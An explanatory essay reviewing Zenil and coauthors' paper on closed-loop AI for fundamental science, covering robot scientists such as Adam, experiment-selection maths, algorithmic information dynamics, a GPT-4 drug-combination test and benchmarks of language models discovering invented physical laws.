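# "The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence" by Hector Zenil and coauthors

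## The paper, its authors and what it set out to explain

The computer scientist Hector Zenil and 21 coauthors posted *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence* online in July 2023. A slightly smaller group published a heavily rewritten version in a journal in February 2026. Zenil and his coauthors argue that AI systems could find new laws of nature by running the whole cycle of scientific discovery, from forming a hypothesis to testing it and choosing the next one. They think language models would help but would not be enough on their own.

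The authors use "fundamental science" to mean the search for new laws and explanatory models, as opposed to better prediction or faster routine work. In a "closed loop", the results of one experiment determine the next hypothesis and the next experiment with little or no human input. A "hypothesis space" is the set of all explanations a method could propose. For example, a program that can only fit straight lines will never propose an elliptical orbit, however many observations of planets it receives. A "language model", such as GPT-4 or Claude, is a neural network that learns to predict text. Language models are one kind of "generative" AI, which produces new text, images or molecules.

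### Versions and authors

The first version, dated 9 July 2023, was a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) with 22 authors. The third version, dated 29 August 2023 and called the 2023 text here, listed 20 authors, without Christopher Williams and Joshua Tenenbaum. The group later sent a rewritten manuscript to the journal *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, which received it on 2 August 2025 and accepted it on 26 January 2026, according to its article page. The journal published it on 11 February 2026, under the same title, as a review article by Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues (2026), again with 20 authors. This 2026 text keeps the earlier plan for a discovery cycle, drops the early history of the field and the list of human failings, and gives far more room to the question of how much control people should keep. Both texts consist of argument and survey, with no new experiments,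 so their case depends heavily on other researchers' findings.

Zenil's own field is algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In symbols,

$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\},$$

where $U$ is a universal computer, $p$ a program and $|p|$ its length in bits. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a low $K$, because a very short program prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. If one thinks of observations as output and of a law as the short program behind them, then discovery becomes a search for programs, and much of Zenil's work on AI in science starts from this picture. (No general procedure computes $K$ exactly, so in practice everyone works with approximations.) King's College London's staff page for Zenil gives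 his post there as senior lecturer, with two doctorates behind it, one in computer science and one in logic and epistemology, and an earlier spell running the Algorithmic Dynamics Lab at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm.

Among the coauthors, Ross King of Cambridge has built machines of the kind the paper describes. King's robot scientist Adam worked on yeast genetics, and its successor Eve on drug screening. Hiroaki Kitano, a systems biologist in Japan, proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge in 2016. According to Scientific American, its aim is an AI system that by 2050 can generate hypotheses, plan experiments and analyse data without human intervention, and make a Nobel-worthy breakthrough. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, studies science itself. In 2011 Evans and Jacob Foster wrote about "metaknowledge", or knowledge about how knowledge comes about. The 2026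 text draws on that work in proposing that machines model the scientific community as well as the physical world.

Zenil and his coauthors know the subject well, but several of them have also spent years promoting the programme that the paper recommends. King (2026) is judging a programme he takes part in when he writes, in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, that progress towards the 2050 goal is ahead of schedule.

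### Three levels of AI in science

Zenil and colleagues sort the uses of AI in science into three levels. At the first, AI extracts information, for instance by mining the literature and combining findings from scattered papers. King recalls an example that predates language models. In 1986, Don Swanson connected research on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No publication had directly linked fish oil to the syndrome, but anyone who read both literatures could have formed the hypothesis.

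At the second level, AI makes existing work more efficient. It automates simulations and analyses, or combines several steps, each with its own settings, into one optimisation. Zenil and his coauthors give the example of AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2020 the second version, AlphaFold 2, competed in CASP, a contest held every two years that scores predicted structures from 0 to 100 by how closely they match those measured in experiments. It scored above 90 for around two-thirds of the proteins. According to King, the public database of its predictions now covers more than 200 million proteins. Zenil and his coauthors still treat AlphaFold as an improvement to established practice, because biologists had already defined the task and the standard of success, and the program predicts structures without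 providing a theory of how the chain folds.

The paper focuses on the third level, where AI discovers new laws or new representations of nature. The 2026 text describes two routes to such discoveries. A model may learn a compact internal description directly from data, or it may search within constraints that people build into it, such as symmetries (for example, the requirement that a law take the same form tomorrow as today). Zenil and colleagues would like machines to find the useful constraints too, instead of receiving them from physicists.

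A program by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson is a partial precedent. It built random equations from mathematical building blocks and improved them by evolutionary search. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (2020) describes how it recovered conservation laws and the equations of motion known as Hamiltonians and Lagrangians from motion-tracking data. Physicists had long known all of these, so the result makes the third level conceivable for small mechanical systems but doesn't show that a machine can discover a law before people do.

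The border between the second and third levels is blurrier than the scheme suggests. The definition of the third level includes "new representations of nature", and AlphaFold must contain some internal representation of how a protein's sequence relates to its shape, or it could not predict so well. It still falls short of the third level because nobody can extract a theory from its internal numbers. The third level therefore also requires the discovery to be intelligible, and in the 2026 text Zenil and coauthors do ask for "transparent and generative representations". They also allow that machines may reach valid results that people do not understand, which is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

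### The 2023 diagnosis

In 2023 Zenil and colleagues judged that AI had barely reached the third level. Their explanation was that AI had succeeded where it had a lot of data and a clear measure of performance. Chess and Go have a winner, and protein folding had a contest score and a large stock of structures that laboratories had already measured. In fundamental science, good data on how scientists arrive at models are hard to find, and no score rises steadily as one gets closer to an undiscovered law. In 2026 Zenil and colleagues repeated that the search methods behind AI's famous successes "have not produced new fundamental laws of nature".

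A large table in the 2023 text gives the diagnosis field by field. It rates 18 classes of AI method as applicable, likely but unproven, or not applicable (or unknown) in more than thirty fields, from mathematics to philosophy. Organic chemistry has a tick in every column. Mathematics has only two, one for expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists, and one for algorithmic dynamics, the family of methods that Zenil helped to develop. The ratings are a consensus among some of the authors, not a measurement, and according to the caption, the table would need an update every quarter.

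It certainly did for mathematics, where FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which pair a generator of candidate solutions with an automatic scorer, went on to find new constructions and algorithms. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) adds that both systems depend on a person to formulate the problem and supply an easy way to evaluate answers. This supports the diagnosis that a clear score was what mattered, but it counts against the table, because many mathematical problems turned out to have such a score. The dependence on people may also be decreasing, since the 2026 paper mentions a system from that year that worked for six days in computational physics without scientific input from humans.

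The statement that AI has found no new law is harder to assess, because few scientific discoveries count as laws. King credits Adam with the first novel discoveries that a machine made through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment, but these concerned yeast genetics and don't contradict the statement. Most human scientists never discover a law either, so the statement could stay true for a long time even as machines contribute a great deal to science. We can therefore infer less from it about the state of AI than it first seems.

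### What automation is meant to repair

Zenil and his coauthors also complain that researchers are prone to confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and crediting evidence that fits what one already believes, and that too many published findings fail when another laboratory tries to replicate them. In the 2023 paper, they present automation as a remedy for both problems and hope it would also open up science to more people.

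A second laboratory has a better chance of repeating an experiment done by a robot, because a robot needs explicit instructions and can log what it does in more detail than most people manage. This prevents replication failures caused by unrecorded differences in procedure, but it does little about samples that are too small or disappointing results that go unpublished.

A program can reduce bias by choosing the experiment that best separates rival hypotheses, roughly as Adam did, whereas a person might choose one likely to support a favourite. But people's preferences can still influence the research because, as Zenil and colleagues themselves noted in 2026, humans still curate the data, set the training parameters, and decide what counts as a satisfactory explanation.

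The other motive is limited human capacity. The scientific literature grows faster than anyone can read it, and in the 2026 text the authors estimate that scientists often need ten to a hundred times more hypothesis-led experiments than people can now perform. They give no calculation or citation for this figure, so it is best read as an impression from experienced researchers.

### An older ambition

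Attempts to automate discovery began in the 1960s with DENDRAL, a Stanford project led by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who worked with Edward Feigenbaum, Carl Djerassi and Bruce Buchanan. DENDRAL combined chemists' rules with a search through candidate structures to work out the structure of molecules from data such as mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. Its extension, Meta-DENDRAL, learned such rules from examples. In 1978, Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Herbert Simon followed with BACON, which looked for equations in tables of numbers. It used rules of thumb such as trying the ratio of two quantities if they rise together, trying their product if one rises as the other falls, and stopping when a result stays constant.

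Even Kepler's third law can be found this way. A planet's distance from the Sun, $D$, and the time it takes to complete one orbit, $P$, rise together, so the first step is to divide them to get $D/P$. This ratio falls as $D$ rises, so the next step is to multiply the two, which gives $D^2/P$. That rises as $D/P$ falls, and multiplying those two gives $D^3/P^2$, which is the same for every planet.

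King and Zenil admire BACON but report the standard objection to it. People had in effect cleaned up the data the program received, so its situation was very different from Kepler's. Someone had also chosen distance and period as the quantities to compare, which already placed the law inside the hypothesis space. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and EURISKO, from the late 1970s and early 1980s, attempted the harder task of generating new concepts and rules of thumb. As of 2026, King considers it unresolved how a machine can invent concepts that its designers never specified. This ability is close to the core of what Zenil and colleagues want from the third level.

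King and Zenil's most direct preparation for the paper was an essay, *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science*, in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, a volume that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published on 26 June 2023, thirteen days before the first version of the preprint. They write that science aims at models that predict what will happen in the real world, so the natural objective for an AI scientist is to predict experimental results as well as possible. This would supply the clear score that fundamental science seems to lack. But they also complain in the essay that AlphaFold, a superb predictor, taught us little about the mechanisms of folding, and Zenil and his coauthors warn in the preprint that the ability to predict will not necessarily lead to new theories. Making prediction the goal is consistent with these reservations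 only if the predictions that count are about experiments quite unlike those used to build the model, where a model that merely fits its data tends to fail and a real explanation should still hold.

The essay also grades automation from Level Zero, science without machines, to Level Five, science without people, in a scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars. At Level Three an AI can choose among models, but humans still supply the space of hypotheses. At Level Four it generates and explores that space itself, starting from data that people supply. King and Zenil thought in 2023 that only robot scientists had reached Level Four. They cited a 2020 workshop whose participants expected Level Four systems to become widespread in 10 to 15 years and Level Five systems in 20 to 30. King's 2026 scale also runs from 0 to 5 but is stricter. It gives only a 3 to a machine that closes the loop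 after humans have fixed the question and the range of experiments. King adds that such a machine may still make an important discovery and that a Level 5 machine may produce trivial or wrong work.

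## How the closed loop is meant to work

Zenil and colleagues divide scientific work into five stages: observing, generating hypotheses, experimenting, evaluating, and integrating the result into the field's existing knowledge. In a closed loop, the last stage supplies the starting point for the next round. Automating only one stage, however well, leaves the loop open because a person still has to read the result and decide what to do with it.

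### The stages of a cycle

Zenil and his coauthors build on the textbook account of scientific method, in which a researcher proposes an explanation, deduces what should happen if it is true, and checks whether it does. A simulation can make the deductions, but proposing explanations is harder because it depends largely on abduction, or reasoning back from an observation to a fact that would explain it. King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, illustrate the difference with yeast. A yeast cell must be able to make the amino acid tryptophan if it grows, so a program can deduce that a cell unable to make tryptophan will not grow. If a cell does not grow, the program can only abduce that it cannot make tryptophan, and this guess needs a test because the cell may lack something else. Zenil and his coauthors favour generating such guesses with algorithmic information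 dynamics (AID), a method that looks for short programs able to produce the data.

The test has to take place in the physical world. In the 2023 text, Zenil and colleagues warn that a system without robots may end up doing only data analysis, which is a tiny part of the cycle. Robots need explicit instructions, so a Japanese project on robotic biology has developed LabCode, a formal language for protocols, and scheduling software that splits a protocol into steps and assigns them to different machines.

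When the results arrive, the system rejects the hypotheses that they contradict. It assigns a probability to each remaining hypothesis and a cost to each possible next experiment. The cost can include a penalty for slow experiments as well as the price of materials. The authors also want the system to simplify the models it keeps. Their example is the four-variable Hodgkin–Huxley model of a nerve cell. Researchers reduced it to the two-variable FitzHugh–Nagumo model by separating fast processes from slow ones, which makes it easier to see which variables matter.

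At the integration stage, the system compares the result with the wider literature. A result that refutes the hypothesis under test may still be valuable for a different question, and Zenil and coauthors expect many lucky discoveries to happen at this point.

A supervising program, which the authors called a "meta-algorithm" in 2023, runs the sequence and decides when to continue, restart or stop. It can return to hypothesis generation if the data contain a gap or anomaly. The authors give no rule for distinguishing an anomaly worth pursuing from a contaminated sample, although much of a scientist's skill goes into that decision. In 2026 they added that the AI that proposes a hypothesis may also end up evaluating it, and suggested that other algorithms or people should check the outcome.

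### Small cycles and larger ones

Zenil and colleagues place these cycles inside a larger one, that of a whole field and its community of scientists. Human curiosity and human problems drive the larger cycle, which supplies the questions. The small cycles are easier to automate because their tasks are well defined. In one arrangement the paper proposes, people look after the larger cycle and provide background knowledge and new insights, while the machine runs the small cycles by itself. A language model could help by breaking a broad aim into pieces small enough to test.

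They don't treat this division as permanent. The fullest automation would include writing, refereeing and disseminating papers. In 2023 they imagined a system that begins with human guidance about which research is meaningful and later works without it. In an April 2026 Robohub interview, *What I’ve learned from 25 years of automated science*, King said that AI systems can generate ideas in constrained spaces, often better than people, but are not close to directing research themselves.

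### The first robot scientist

King's machines are practical examples of a small cycle. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes a semi-automated predecessor of Adam that worked on baker's yeast. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, and biologists can obtain strains that each lack one of them. Some of these strains cannot grow on a basic medium that suits normal yeast unless the right nutrient is added. The nutrients that restore a strain's growth therefore show which chemical step it has lost.

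Craven (2009) gives an example in a university lecture, *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*. One yeast mutant failed to grow with added chorismate but grew with added prephenate. Yeast normally turns chorismate into prephenate, so the missing gene probably encodes the enzyme for that step.

The machine had to rediscover links of this kind for the genes involved in making three amino acids. Its software contained a map of the reactions but not the genes behind them. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the machine had eight mutants and nine nutrients to work with. Using the nutrients singly or in pairs gives 45 combinations per mutant, or 360 experiments in total, which would have taken more than 180 days to run. The team allowed five rounds, or about ten days. The nutrients also differed in price, with anthranilate at 10 on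 the team's relative scale and phosphoenol pyruvate at 9,375.

### Choosing by probability and price

The software looked for the cheapest route to a single surviving hypothesis. If $H$ is the set of hypotheses still standing and $T$ the set of available experiments, the minimum expected cost is

$$EC(H,T)=\min_{t\in T}\big[\,C_t+p(t)\,EC(H_t^{+},T-t)+(1-p(t))\,EC(H_t^{-},T-t)\,\big].$$

Here $C_t$ is the price of experiment $t$, $p(t)$ is the probability of a positive result, and $H_t^{+}$ and $H_t^{-}$ are the hypotheses that would survive a positive or a negative one. To get $p(t)$, the program adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that predict a positive result. Craven explains that those probabilities depend on how well each hypothesis compresses the observations so far. This is close to Zenil's picture of a law as a short program.

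An exact solution would mean comparing whole trees of possible experiments, which quickly becomes intractable. King and colleagues therefore estimated the future cost by multiplying the average price of the remaining experiments by

$$J_H=-\sum_{h\in H}p(h)\,\lfloor\log_2 p(h)\rfloor ,$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. $J_H$ is roughly the number of yes-or-no experiments needed to single out the right hypothesis. It is 0 for one hypothesis, 1 for two equally probable ones and 2 for four. For three it is also 2, because of the rounding.

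Suppose that four hypotheses about a gene are equally probable and that later experiments cost £40 on average. Experiment A costs £10 and gives a positive result only if the first hypothesis is true, so it has one chance in four of settling the question and otherwise leaves three candidates. Experiment B costs £20 and always leaves two. The estimates are

$$A:\;10+\tfrac14\cdot 0+\tfrac34\,(40\times 2)=70,$$

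$$B:\;20+\tfrac12\,(40\times 1)+\tfrac12\,(40\times 1)=60.$$

B is the better buy even though it costs twice as much. But if later experiments cost only £10, the total is £25 for A and £30 for B, so A is the better buy. The totals are equal when later experiments cost £20.

In the laboratory, King and colleagues found that this strategy cut costs threefold compared with always choosing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredfold compared with choosing at random. In earlier simulations, reported in *Combining inductive logic programming, active learning and robotics*, Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues (2001) found that the method reached 80% accuracy in 4 days, against 6 for random choice and 10 for the cheapest-first rule, but the cheapest-first rule cost less in total. The method was faster in both the simulations and the laboratory, so the evidence for the gain in speed is stronger than the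 evidence for the saving.

The team also compared the robot with nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. In a passage Craven quotes, they report no significant difference between the robot and the best human performance in the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy. Scientific American's *Robot Scientist As Effective As Humans At Lab Work* added that the robot spent less. Nine people are too few to establish that the two were equally good, and the task suited a program because every hypothesis had the same simple form, matching one gene to one reaction. People did no intellectual work in designing or interpreting the experiments, according to King and colleagues, but they still carried the plates in and out of the incubators.

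### Adam

King's group commissioned Adam at the end of 2005 to remove the manual steps. In the *Supporting Online Material* to their 2009 results, the team report that Adam repeated the earlier experiments and did slightly better. They also gave it a problem with no known answer, which was to find the genes for "orphan" enzymes in yeast. Biologists had good reason to think these enzymes existed but did not know which genes encoded them.

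*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how the cycle ran. The software picked an orphan enzyme from a model of yeast metabolism, looked up the genes for the same enzyme in other organisms, and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each good match became a hypothesis about which gene encodes the enzyme. The model then predicted which nutrients should affect a strain without the matching gene. Robots grew that strain and normal yeast with and without those nutrients, starting up to 1,000 experiments a day, and statistical software decided whether the growth curves really differed.

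Adam generated 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve of the hypotheses had no previous supporting evidence and passed a statistical test at the 5% level. Six others already had good support in the literature, which made them a useful check on the method. The team verified three of the conclusions with conventional experiments.

Adam's conclusion that a gene called BCY1 is the source of the enzyme glutaminase was probably wrong. All 11 nutrients that should have affected a strain without glutaminase did affect the BCY1 mutant, and a difference that clear would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. But the team found a problem by reading the literature. BCY1 also helps regulate other enzymes, which may be enough to explain the result. Adam's model of metabolism did not include this kind of regulation, so Adam could not have generated that hypothesis, and more rounds of the same experiment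 would only have strengthened the original conclusion.

This is a good reason to consider the larger cycle. Adam could run for days on its own, but people had chosen to study yeast, what type of question to ask and what the model contained, and one of those choices caused the error.

### The time equation

In the 2026 text, Zenil and colleagues try to express in symbols whether people speed up such a system or slow it down. They write $T_H$ for the timescale of human-led science, $T_M$ for that of a fully automated system, and $C_{int}$ for the overhead of interaction, such as the time a person needs to make sense of the machine's output. For a team they give

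$$T_{H+M}=T_H+T_M+C_{int}$$

and ask when $T_{H+M}<\min(T_H,T_M)$, in other words when the team is faster than the person alone and also faster than the machine alone. They call this an open question and expect the answer to vary from field to field.

With these definitions the answer is never. Both times are positive and the overhead cannot be negative, so the sum always exceeds either time alone. If a person needs 100 hours alone and a machine needs 40, the equation gives the team 140 hours even with no overhead. The authors suggest in their conclusion that AI alone may be faster than human-AI work because of "additive constants", but their equation guarantees this whatever the measured times are.

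The question makes sense if the terms in the sum are the shares of the work that each partner does within the team. With $t_H$ and $t_M$ for those shares, the condition becomes

$$t_H+t_M+C_{int}<\min(T_H,T_M).$$

Suppose the person spends 5 hours ruling out unpromising directions, which cuts the machine's work from 40 hours to 20, and communication takes another 5 hours. The team then needs 30 hours, 10 fewer than the machine alone. This total assumes that the partners take turns, so they would need less than 30 hours if they worked at the same time.

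Zenil and coauthors also suggest that in highly automated fields such as materials design, $C_{int}$ could approach zero and produce "exponential speed-ups". This doesn't follow from the equation either. $C_{int}$ is an added term, so removing it would only reduce the 30 hours in the example to 25. For an exponential speed-up, each cycle would have to shorten the next by some constant factor, and the equation doesn't include such an effect.

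Physical processes also limit the gain. In the 2004 experiments, each round took about 6 hours of preparation and at least 24 hours of growth, according to Aberystwyth University, so even with instant reasoning, each result would have taken about 30 hours. Zenil and his coauthors acknowledge that validation and coordination can take up most of the cycle, which is a more useful observation than the equation.

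### Evidence on human-AI teams

Zenil and colleagues cite radiology studies as evidence that teams of humans and AI can disappoint. In one study of 140 radiologists working on 15 chest X-ray tasks, AI assistance improved the performance of some and worsened that of others. In a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the accuracy of experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 45.5% when an AI system gave them wrong suggestions. The drop was attributed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily.

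These figures don't include the radiologists' accuracy without AI, so we can't calculate from them how often a system would have to err before its users would do better alone. The findings also concern accuracy, whereas the inequality concerns time, so they are more relevant to the design of the loop. The proposed loop would use people as checkpoints, and specialists who are right less than half the time when the AI is wrong would not catch most of its errors.

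Their example on the other side is freestyle chess, in which players may consult computers. They say that the strongest teams combine people and machines, but cite no match results. King told Robohub that AI on its own is not yet better than humans, and that a human with AI is better than a human alone. If both statements are true, the team does better work than either partner alone. That is hard to reconcile with the suggestion, in a paper King co-wrote, published two months earlier, that AI alone may be the fastest option, unless the fastest option does not produce the best work. King's view rests on long experience, but the interview contains no measurements to support it.

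### Laboratories in 2026

By 2026 laboratories had many closed loops, but few tested explanations. King told Robohub that most systems optimise something, for example by searching for a better battery material, and he includes the drug-screening robot Eve in this group. Such a system may find an excellent material without showing why it works. King thinks closed-loop automation has already transformed early-stage drug design, partly because robots move liquids more easily than solids.

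People still do some of the physical work, even in recent examples. Zenil and colleagues describe a 2025 study of breast cancer drugs as the first closed loop of its kind, but human scientists helped test the drug combinations that a language model proposed.

King's current project, Genesis, returns to basic questions about how yeast cells work, on a much larger scale than Adam. Its design includes 1,000 small computer-controlled bioreactors with a continuous flow of nutrients, which can control how fast the microorganisms grow. People set the research plan. King wants to understand yeast first, then human cells, then organs, but finds that funders generally prefer practical work on human cells now.

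## What language models can and cannot contribute

Adam could generate its hypotheses about yeast with a fixed procedure because every question had the same form. A closed loop that handles more varied questions needs a more general source of hypotheses, and in 2023 Zenil and his coauthors did not think language models could be that source.

### The argument of 2023

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Training one to propose good hypotheses would require examples of good hypotheses for that kind of problem. A field that lacks an explanation has no such examples, so Zenil and colleagues (2023) regard the plan as circular.

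A developer could use past hypotheses, sorted into valid and rejected ones, but Zenil and his coauthors object that this would bias the search towards parts of the hypothesis space that scientists have already explored. They apply the same reasoning to all statistical machine learning and conclude that other methods should generate the hypotheses while language models translate. A language model could also break broad aims into smaller tasks, turn a written protocol into instructions for a robot, and turn the output of an obscure program into readable prose. Zenil and his coauthors still want a separate system to check the language model, because its explanation may not match the computation behind its answer.

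The problem is less circular than it looks, because a network can also learn by trial and error if something scores its attempts. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and Zenil and colleagues cite its "alien" strategies in the 2026 text as an example of a machine going beyond human intuition. The objection about bias also applies to people, since every scientist learns from past hypotheses, and to Adam, which took all its candidates from genes that biologists had already identified elsewhere. A biased generator can still be useful if it often suggests promising hypotheses and experiments can rule out the wrong ones.

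The 2023 text isn't consistent on this point either. A few pages before ruling out neural networks, it says that language models could construct "unique hypotheses", propose causes that researchers had overlooked, and perhaps find laws in data much as they learn grammar from sentences. Language models are neural networks, so the general argument against neural networks should rule out all of this.

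### Searching for short programs

The authors would rather generate hypotheses with algorithmic information dynamics (AID), the search for short programs that reproduce the data.

Suppose the data are a string of 40 binary digits that alternate between 1 and 0. One program, 12 bits long, amounts to "print 10 twenty times". Another is 45 bits long and simply contains the 40 digits, plus 5 bits for the instruction to print them. Both reproduce the data perfectly. If each program $p$ gets the weight $2^{-|p|}$, where $|p|$ is its length in bits, the ratio of their weights is

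$$\frac{2^{-12}}{2^{-45}}=2^{33}\approx 8.6\ \text{billion}.$$

The weight is the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. That chance is one in 4,096 for the short program and about one in 35 trillion for the long one. The short program also contains a rule that suggests the 41st digit, whereas the long one only copies the first 40.

AID then perturbs the system and checks how the length of the shortest program changes. Flipping the 17th digit adds about 6 bits, because the program needs an exception for that position. Removing the last two digits hardly changes the length, since the program only has to count to nineteen instead of twenty. In a real system, the perturbation might be switching off a gene. A large change in length suggests that the perturbed part matters to the mechanism, which a correlation alone would not establish.

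Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general. Proving that 12 bits is the minimum here would require ruling out all 4,095 shorter programs. Some stop quickly with the wrong output, but others keep running, and they might stop with the right output after a million years or never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell these cases apart. A search can therefore find a 12-bit explanation but can't, in general, prove that it is the simplest.

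A practical search can avoid getting stuck by running many programs in turn, a few steps at a time (dovetailing). But the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit of length, and a serious scientific theory is much longer than 45 bits. The 2023 text acknowledges that the search will need heuristics (rules of thumb about where to look). This weakens the case for AID over language models, because AID's main attraction was an unbiased search of the whole hypothesis space, and every heuristic introduces a bias. A language model is a large store of heuristics about which explanations tend to work, so it might be more useful for proposing candidates for an algorithmic method to check than for translating the results afterwards.

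The weights also depend on the programming language. A language with a short built-in command for a complicated pattern makes that pattern look simple, and for short strings this can change the ranking. In 2026, Zenil and colleagues called uncomputability a "defining feature of creativity" rather than a flaw, but that doesn't much help someone who has to run the search. Neither text names a law of nature that AID has discovered.

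### What changed by 2026

The 2026 text is friendlier to language models, mostly through small changes of wording.

| Subject | 2023 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI in fundamental science so far | "little to no contributions" | "limited contributions" |
| Neural networks as generators of hypotheses | "unlikely to be useful" | "poorly suited", said only of conventional networks |
| Depth needed for "any breakthrough" | Language models currently lack it | The sentence is gone |
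| Table of AI methods by field | No column for language models | A column with a tick for all 34 fields |

The reasoning behind the verdict has hardly changed. Zenil and colleagues still warn that training on past hypotheses reinforces human biases, and add that a system that replays historical patterns cannot go beyond the limits of its training data. Two paragraphs later, they cite their own experiment with GPT-4 as proof that language models can help to produce hypotheses. They don't explain how to reconcile this with their warning. They may mean that language models can find new combinations within existing knowledge but not new kinds of explanation, which would be a testable claim.

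Zenil and coauthors justify the new column by pointing out that human science rests on language, which language models can now handle. That is a reason to expect language models to be of some use in every field, if only for reading papers. But the column doesn't help a chemist or a mathematician choose a method, because every field gets the same tick. It is also hard to reconcile with the abstract, which rejects a blanket policy of using language models everywhere. Apart from the new column, the row for mathematics has kept its two ticks from 2023.

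The 2026 text also brings the two approaches closer together. It describes AID as combining algorithmic information theory with causal inference and statistical machine learning, and says that joining AID to language models should bring a significant advance. The language model would still be the bridge between people and the "alien" hypotheses that AID finds.

### The authors' test of GPT-4

Zenil and coauthors cite an experiment from *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*. Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 for pairs of affordable drugs that would work together against the breast cancer cell line MCF7 while sparing a line of non-cancerous breast cells. They reasoned that a language model's tendency to make things up, which is harmful elsewhere, could be useful here because a laboratory can test the inventions.

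GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs, all made up of drugs for other conditions, such as alcoholism, high cholesterol and parasitic worms. The team found none of the pairs in the cancer literature, although other researchers had already tested several of the individual drugs on MCF7.

The team scored each pair by how much better it worked than the more effective of its two drugs alone. Three of the 12 pairs, with scores of 4.83, 3.29 and 2.49, scored higher than both positive controls, which are treatments expected to work. The team then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for more pairs. Three of the four new pairs had positive scores, between 0.56 and 1.81, and the fourth scored −2.49.

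This is a lenient measure of synergy. Suppose one drug kills 30% of the cells and another kills 20%. If they act independently, the pair should kill 44%, because the second drug also kills 20% of the 70% that survive the first. A pair that kills only 35% still scores 5, because it beats the better drug by five percentage points. Users of SynergyFinder, the software the team used, commonly treat scores between −10 and 10 as additive and only scores above 10 as likely synergy. No pair reached 10 overall, though disulfiram with simvastatin passed 10 within its best range of doses. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues call the pairs with positive scores in the first round "additive".

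The controls are a weak point too. GPT-4 chose them, and the team concede that choosing the controls themselves might have been wiser. One positive control scored 1.02. The other, fulvestrant with palbociclib, scored −2.59, and nine of GPT-4's 12 pairs scored better. Those two drugs were supposed to represent standard treatment, so either the pair was a poor control for this test or the score is of little use for predicting which combinations help patients.

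The team describe no comparison with pairs chosen at random or by experts, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 did better than a pharmacologist, or than someone picking at random from a list of drugs already known to be toxic to these cells. The improvement in the second round could also be luck. Five of the first 12 pairs had positive scores, and at that rate at least three of four new pairs would have positive scores about one time in five.

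Some of GPT-4's explanations were wrong. It wrote that itraconazole, an antifungal drug, would damage the cancer cells' membranes. Itraconazole does this to fungi by blocking the production of ergosterol, which mammalian cells don't make. When the team asked GPT-4 whether mammalian cells make ergosterol, it correctly answered no. GPT-4 gave this mistaken explanation for the pair with the highest score in the first round, itraconazole with the blood pressure drug atenolol, which the team did not retest. The three pairs that the team did retest all kept positive scores, but two of the scores moved by about 1.4 points, a large change when most scores were so small. In a final round, GPT-4 suggested celecoxib with quinacrine, a pair it had already proposed and that had scored −2.21.

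In the experiment, GPT-4 produced new hypotheses that were specific enough to test, and some held up on a generous measure. That is enough to reject the view that a neural network cannot generate hypotheses at all. But the experiment only searched for pairs among familiar drugs, a hypothesis space that people had already defined, so it can't show whether language models can find a new kind of explanation.

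### Worlds with invented laws

Simulated worlds test that question better, because a model can't recall the right answer if researchers have made up the laws of physics.

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 such worlds. Some contain invisible particles, and in others the forces change over time or gravity weakens with distance in an unfamiliar way. The model is told that the physics may be unusual, but not how. In each of a fixed number of rounds, it places particles and receives slightly noisy records of their motion. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts how new particles will move. To pass, the model needs a program error below 10% on a normalised scale and a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 for its explanation, which another language model grades using a rubric written by people.

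In May 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26% of the worlds on one attempt and 50% within five. GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%. No other model passed more than about 9% within five attempts. Both leading models did better when they chose their own experiments than when the computer chose them at random, so they were doing more than fitting curves to the data they were given.

The models' failures partly support Zenil and his coauthors. The hardest worlds had hidden structure, such as an extra dimension or several species of particle. GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving with more rounds, but its explanations stopped improving after the fourth. Wiemann and colleagues think it settled on a type of law early and then adjusted the numbers. They trace most of its failures to not considering the right type of law, as one would expect from a search biased towards familiar physics. Some failures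 had a simpler cause, though. One model missed a force that varied over time because it took measurements at too few moments.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, a 2026 benchmark of 14 models, shows a similar pattern. One task uses a hidden, altered version of the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration. All 14 models recovered the published law, but none fully recovered the altered one.

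Later scores on DiscoverPhysics are higher. *A bittersweet lesson in the learning* (amorehead, 2026), a newsletter on AI in science, reports that Claude Fable 5 had a clear lead by July, but gives no figures. In September, *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed how much the system around a language model matters. In this system, GPT-5.5 keeps several rival causal models, each stating which quantities affect which others and by what equations. The system chooses experiments for which the causal models predict different results, and records the predictions in advance. It then revises the models that fail, and rejects any revision that contradicts earlier results.

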